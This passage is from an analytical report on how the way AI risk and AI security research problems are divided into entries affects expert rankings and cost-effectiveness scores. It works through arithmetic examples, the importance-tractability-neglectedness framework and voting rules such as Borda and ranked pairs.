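Some of the top five also don't meet the conditions for sharing a scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, told Burnham that competition between developers is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If competition leads a company to release an unsafe model that someone then uses for a cyberattack, the same damage could raise the scores of three subdomains.

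Saeri and colleagues accept that their categories are broad. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category, for instance, includes both governments' autonomous weapons and individuals' misuse of ordinary AI tools. They chose not to divide the categories further because the experts already had to rate each risk in two scenarios and then judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, and the number who claimed expertise in a subdomain ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. To avoid this difference, another question had everyone choose up to three main concerns from all 24 subdomains. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity. Specialists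 may know that it does less damage than outsiders fear, or people may worry about it for reasons the severity scale does not capture.

In another scenario, governments and companies take practical, cost-effective measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls to 7%, while the figures for dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm are all 12%. The size of each fall is an imperfect guide to tractability because, as Saeri and colleagues caution, risks with higher scores had further to fall and different experts may have imagined different measures.

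They did not ask whether any particular measure would work, or what research would contribute. Dangerous capabilities top their list, and evaluations of such capabilities did well in the IAPS survey, but one result does not confirm the other. An evaluation can reveal that a model could help with a cyberattack, but it prevents harm only if somebody then changes the model or restricts its use. An expert could rate dangerous capabilities as the worst risk and still think the next $10 million should go to security.

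## Whether a ranking can survive a change of problem size

Someone had to divide the subject into entries before experts could rank them, and a sceptic could use this fact to argue against ranking research problems at all:

1. The order of the entries depends on how somebody divides the field.
2. No way of dividing the field is better than the others.
3. Nobody should follow an order that depends on an arbitrary choice.
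4. So nobody should follow any ranking of research problems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to keep a ranking has to reject one of them. For many kinds of ranking, the first premise follows from arithmetic.

### What splitting does to value for money

Suppose that value and cost both add up, so that an entry is worth the sum of what its parts are worth and costs the sum of what they cost. If part i has value vᵢ and cost cᵢ, and the whole has value V and cost C, then

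V/C = Σᵢ (cᵢ/C) × (vᵢ/cᵢ)

The whole problem's value per unit of cost is therefore the average of its parts' values per unit of cost, weighted by each part's cost.

Take an entry worth 10 points at a cost of 10. It yields 1 point per unit of cost and ranks below a rival that yields 1.5. Someone then splits it into two parts:

| Entry | Value | Cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
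| Rival | – | – | 1.5 |
| Whole, before the split | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Second part | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |

The first part now ranks above the rival, although nobody has changed their mind about what any of the work is worth.

Because a subject's score is the average of its parts' scores, at least one part scores higher than the whole unless all the parts are equal. Someone who wants a subject to rise in this kind of ranking can therefore often split it. In a ranking by total value, each part is worth less than the whole, so merging moves a subject up.

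Ratings from 1 to 5 do not add up in this way. An expert who rates an entry 4 for importance might rate its two halves 4 and 3. The arithmetic therefore cannot show how splitting entries would have changed the promise scores from O'Brien and colleagues, because that depends on how the experts would have rated the new list.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many people who compare large problems use three factors: how much good solving the problem would do, how much progress extra resources would bring, and how few resources it already has. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, created the framework, which is popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that gives careers advice, calls the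 factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. It defines them so that they multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 points, that it receives $10 million a year, and that doubling its funding would solve 5% of it. The extra $10 million would then bring 50 points, or 5 points per million dollars. If somebody divides the problem into two identical halves, each is worth 500 points and receives $5 million. Doubling the funding of one half would bring 25 points, which is still 5 points per million dollars, because the smaller scale and the greater neglectedness cancel out.

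But the halves are rarely identical. If doubling the money solves 9% of one half and 1% of the other, the first yields 9 points per million and the second yields 1. Another problem that yields 6 points per million would rank above the whole problem but below its better half.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that how pressing a problem looks depends on how broadly it is defined. For instance, fighting malaria looks more pressing than global health because malaria is an especially promising health problem to work on. 80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with this, but warns that comparing a narrow problem with a broad one can mislead people, and that someone with a motive could redefine a problem to make it look more or less pressing.

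A worse mistake is to change the definition of the problem halfway through. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and then adds the scores. A field that receives $100 million a year scores 6 for neglectedness, and a line of research that receives $1 million scores 10. Suppose a supporter of that line of research combines the scale of the dangers the whole field exists to prevent with the neglectedness of this one approach. This adds 4 points, a hundredfold error. A 4-point gap is also where 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem is a better choice than another.

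The forum post *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* describes a similar problem in debates. A critic of a cause area picks out its ineffective projects while a supporter picks out the effective ones, so they disagree about the area even though they agree about every project in it. The supporter may also define the area narrowly when a critic attacks it, then more broadly to include other favourite projects. The post presents this as a theoretical worry and does not claim that anyone has done it.

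### Splitting an entry on the AI security list

Gekker and colleagues used a different formula for the cost-effectiveness of projects in AI security:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project that a reader might start. Since the researchers did not know how much each existing project contributed, they divided the subject's importance equally among all the projects, including the new one. A fifth project therefore gets credit for a fifth of the importance.

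Suppose an entry has an importance of 30, an effort of 2 and four existing efforts. If somebody cuts it in half and all three quantities halve, each half scores two thirds more than the whole did:

| Entry | Importance | Effort | Existing efforts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 30 | 2 | 4 | 30 / (2 × 5) = 3 |
| Each half | 15 | 1 | 2 | 15 / (1 × 3) = 5 |
| Each quarter | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 / (0.5 × 2) = 7.5 |

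The score rises here because the formula counts efforts without regard to their size. The parts are identical, unlike those in the earlier examples, so the increase doesn't reveal a promising part of the problem. Each of the four existing efforts was big enough for the whole entry, but after the split each still counts as one effort on a task half as large. If all four had covered both halves, the count would have stayed at four and the score at 3. An entry with no existing efforts would also keep its score, so splitting helps crowded subjects most.

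### Three entries merged into one

Gekker and colleagues merged three of their projects on sharing information into a single priority. They rank it second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness in their published lists, but give no score for the combination.

The estimate below is this report's own, based on their rounded scores and the assumption that the denominators of the three projects can be added together. Dividing each project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives its denominator, which is effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one.

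| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for incident reporting | 32.50 | 0.59 | 55 |
| Sharing intelligence on threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 | 334 |
| Organisations for sharing information | 37.89 | 0.08 | 474 |
| Total | 117.14 | – | 863 |

If the merged entry is as important as the most important of the three, it scores 46.75 / 863, or about 0.05. If its importance is the sum of the three importance scores, it scores about 0.14. Both are below 0.48, the lowest score on the published cost-effectiveness list, so the merged entry would not have made the list. The highest possible importance, 100, would give it only 0.12.

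The assumption could be too harsh, because one team might do all three projects with less effort than three separate teams. But even if the merged project needed no more than the most demanding of the three and kept the full importance of 117.14, it would score 0.25. The assumption could also be too generous, because the denominator would be larger than 863 if effort and existing efforts each added up separately.

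The merged priority is sixth on the list because its cheapest part ranked highly. A funder who reads only the list may conclude that building new organisations for sharing information is among the most cost-effective options in AI security, but the underlying scores suggest this only for the recommendations.

Merging the three projects also brought a project on a different subject into the published top ten for importance. Two of the three had been in the top ten, so combining them left nine entries. Gekker and colleagues filled the gap with the project in 11th place, the risk management framework for AI agents.

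### Splitting votes

Polls that limit the number of choices are also sensitive to splitting. When the economist Nicolaus Tideman was 12, he ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) uses this election to introduce the idea of clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. Michelle and Charlotte would have been clones if each girl's voters had all ranked the other second. In that case, Michelle would have beaten Tideman by 23 votes to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

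Surveys of research priorities often ask experts to choose their top three. Suppose 60 of 100 experts choose evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and 50 choose interpretability. The organisers then split evaluations into two entries, one for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons, and every expert ranks the two next to each other.

If all 60 experts had ranked evaluations third, each would have room for only one of the new entries. If their votes split evenly, the two entries would get 30 each and fall behind interpretability. If the experts had ranked evaluations first or second, they would have room for both entries, which would get 60 votes each and take the top two places. They would also have to drop their previous third choice, and if that was interpretability for 40 of them, its total would fall from 50 to 10.

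When Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their main concerns, weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation with 23.5%. If weapons and cyberattacks had been listed separately, and each supporter of the combined entry had chosen only one, either would have needed nearly nine tenths of their votes to stay in first place.

Asking experts to rank everything may not solve the problem. Under the Borda rule, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate that voter ranks lower. If 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, A wins by 60 points to 40. Suppose we add a clone of B that every voter ranks just below B. A now gets two points from each of its 60 supporters, for a total of 120. B gets one point from each of those 60 voters and two from each of its own 40, for a total of 140. The clone makes B win under the Borda rule, whereas a clone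 made Michelle lose under ordinary voting.

Some voting rules avoid both effects. Under the alternative vote, organisers repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and pass each of those votes to the next candidate on the voter's list. When a clone drops out, its votes go to the remaining clones, so the group loses nothing by having several members. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer showed that the single transferable vote, which is the same rule when there is one winner, is the only rule in a broad family of elimination rules with such a property. But Tideman considered the alternative vote seriously flawed, partly because moving up a voter's list can make a candidate lose.

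He proposed another rule, ranked pairs. Organisers compare every two candidates head to head, then accept the results in order, starting with the largest margin and skipping any that contradict those already accepted. This produces a complete ranking, which suits a research agenda better than a single winner.

A survey with more than 100 entries would need to collect these rankings in stages, because few experts could put all the entries in order. The parts of a research problem are also seldom true clones. An expert might rank biological evaluations third and cyber evaluations fortieth, and none of these guarantees would then apply. But a funder may then learn something useful from a change in the ranking, because it reflects the expert's view that one part of the problem matters much more than the other.

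### The decision supplies the unit

The first premise therefore holds for several common kinds of ranking, though not for every division of every entry. The second premise is weaker, because people usually rank problems to make a decision, and that decision limits which divisions make sense. For example, an entry as broad as robustness would not help a student choose a thesis topic.

The same person may need different units at different times. The 80,000 Hours careers guide *How to choose which world problem to focus on* suggests the same steps for choosing between pandemic prevention and global health as for choosing between malaria and HIV research once someone has committed to health. A broad unit makes sense for the first choice because a career lasts decades and includes many projects. Replies to the forum post on cause areas similarly say that broad areas help people decide which skills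 to learn and find others with related knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues chose their unit, $10 million over two years, because it was a practical scale for people who had to allocate resources soon. They say that any definition of importance or tractability affects the results, and that theirs disadvantages research that needs more than two years. A government planning a ten-year programme should expect a different ranking, because longer research would not be at the same disadvantage.

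However, specifying a sum of money does not determine where an entry's boundaries lie. A broad heading contains many ways to spend $10 million, and experts may disagree about its score only because they have different projects in mind. In the thesis chapter *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, the philosopher Michael Plant argues that when people compare the priority of two problems, they are really comparing the best solutions they know of for each. On this view, the whole entry in the first example should score 2.0, like its better part, so it ranks above the rival both before and after the split.

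This rule removes much of the effect of splitting. The top entry will contain the best project no matter how the field is divided. Lower places can still change, because good projects that share one entry on a coarse list may have separate entries on a finer one.

The difficulty is that judges must already know the projects. Plant compares problems to buckets that people search for the best item. Someone who looks quickly and misses a good solution will throw the bucket away and have little reason to look there again. One commenter on the forum post doubts that anyone knows the best solution in each area, but argues that people can still make educated guesses about which areas contain unusually good ones. The commenter adds that the second-best and third-best projects also matter, because a large funder may spend so much on the best one that further money would do more good elsewhere.

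A sceptic can still object to rankings that serve no particular decision. A list of "the most important problems in AI safety" written for students, foundations and governments alike has no natural size for the problems it ranks, and its exact order has little meaning.

### Orders that hold across divisions

The third premise also fails, because even if the choice of how to divide the problems is arbitrary, parts of the ranking may be the same under every division, and nobody has to discard those parts.

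By the averaging rule, if every project under one heading scores higher than every project under another, the first heading ranks higher however anyone divides them. Suppose each project under the first yields between 3 and 8 points per unit of cost, and each project under the second yields between 0.5 and 2. Any entry made from projects under only one heading must score within that heading's range, so entries from the first always rank above entries from the second. An entry that combines projects from both headings could score in between, but it would not change the order of the others.

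If the ranges overlap, the order depends on how the problems are divided. In the first example, the whole's two parts scored 2.0 and 0.33, on either side of the rival's 1.5. A careful person would not rank the whole against the rival until somebody had looked at the parts. The result is a partial order, in which only some pairs are ranked.

Funders seldom know the range of every project, so they may have to rely on large gaps between the headings themselves. A part's value per unit of cost equals that of the whole entry, multiplied by the part's share of the value and divided by its share of the cost. In the first example, the better part had 80% of the value and 40% of the cost, so it scored twice as high as the whole. If somebody splits an entry into four parts of equal cost, a part can score at most four times as high as the whole, even if it has all the value.

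On 80,000 Hours' scale, a factor of four is about 1.2 points, well short of the 4 points it requires before it trusts a difference. Four points is a hundredfold gap, and part of an entry could close it only by having nearly all of the entry's value at about 1% of its cost. 80,000 Hours chose the threshold because its scores are imprecise, but the threshold also keeps most ordinary splits from changing a ranking. There may be fewer hundredfold gaps than the scores show, because 80,000 Hours does not believe that the best problems are 10,000 times better than others, as some of its scores imply.

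In the AI security scores, auditing protocols are at 1.74 and confidential computing is at 0.02, a gap of roughly 70 times or more that an ordinary split probably would not close. Incident reporting and technical security standards are at 0.59 and 0.54, and a small change to the boundaries of either could reverse their order. Grouping projects into three or four tiers would preserve the large difference without treating the small one as meaningful, although projects near the edge of a tier could still move.

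Plant's first step also gives a rough ranking. People can reject a problem without studying each solution if they know that nothing they do will make progress on it, that others will solve it anyway, or that it is too small to matter. If one of these reasons applies to every possible project under a heading, it still applies however anyone divides the heading. But it has to apply to partial solutions too, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs when full robustness is out of reach.

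### When a finer list helps

These replies leave open the practical choice of how far to divide an entry. In the first example, an entry on the coarse list scored poorly as a whole, although one part of it was good. Suppose the funder has 10 units to spend and the rival can use all of them, yielding 1.5 points per unit. With the coarse list, the funder backs the rival and gets 15 points. With the finer list, the funder spends 4 units on the better part for 8 points and the other 6 on the rival for 9 points, a total of 17.

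Finer division can also mislead, because the values of the parts do not always add up to the value of the whole. Imagine a system that detects sabotage by AI agents, at a cost of 4, and a trained team that responds to its alarms, at a cost of 6. Together they are worth 20 points, or 2 points per unit of cost, which ranks them above the rival. Separately, each is worth nothing, because the system needs someone to answer its alarms and the team needs alarms to answer.

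When a finer list scores the detector and the team separately, a judge who assumes that nobody will fund the other part gives each a score of zero. The funder then spends all 10 units on the rival and gets 15 points instead of 20. A judge who assumes that the other part will exist credits each with the full 20 points, so the detector scores 5 per unit and the team 3.3. A funder with only 4 units would then buy the detector, the top entry, and get no points because the team would be missing.

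80,000 Hours thinks that whole problem areas usually have diminishing returns, and that any increasing returns might occur at very small scales. If so, the averaging rule is more likely to fail for narrow entries than for broad ones.

The three projects on sharing information could be either kind of case. The recommendations for incident reporting score about seven times as high as the organisations for sharing information. If companies would follow the recommendations without a new organisation, merging the two hid a good investment. If the recommendations are worth little until there is somewhere to send the reports, 0.59 is too high for the recommendations alone, and the merged score of 0.05 to 0.14 is closer to what a funder would get. Gekker and colleagues did not ask the workshop's participants to rate combinations of projects, so we cannot tell from their scores which is true.
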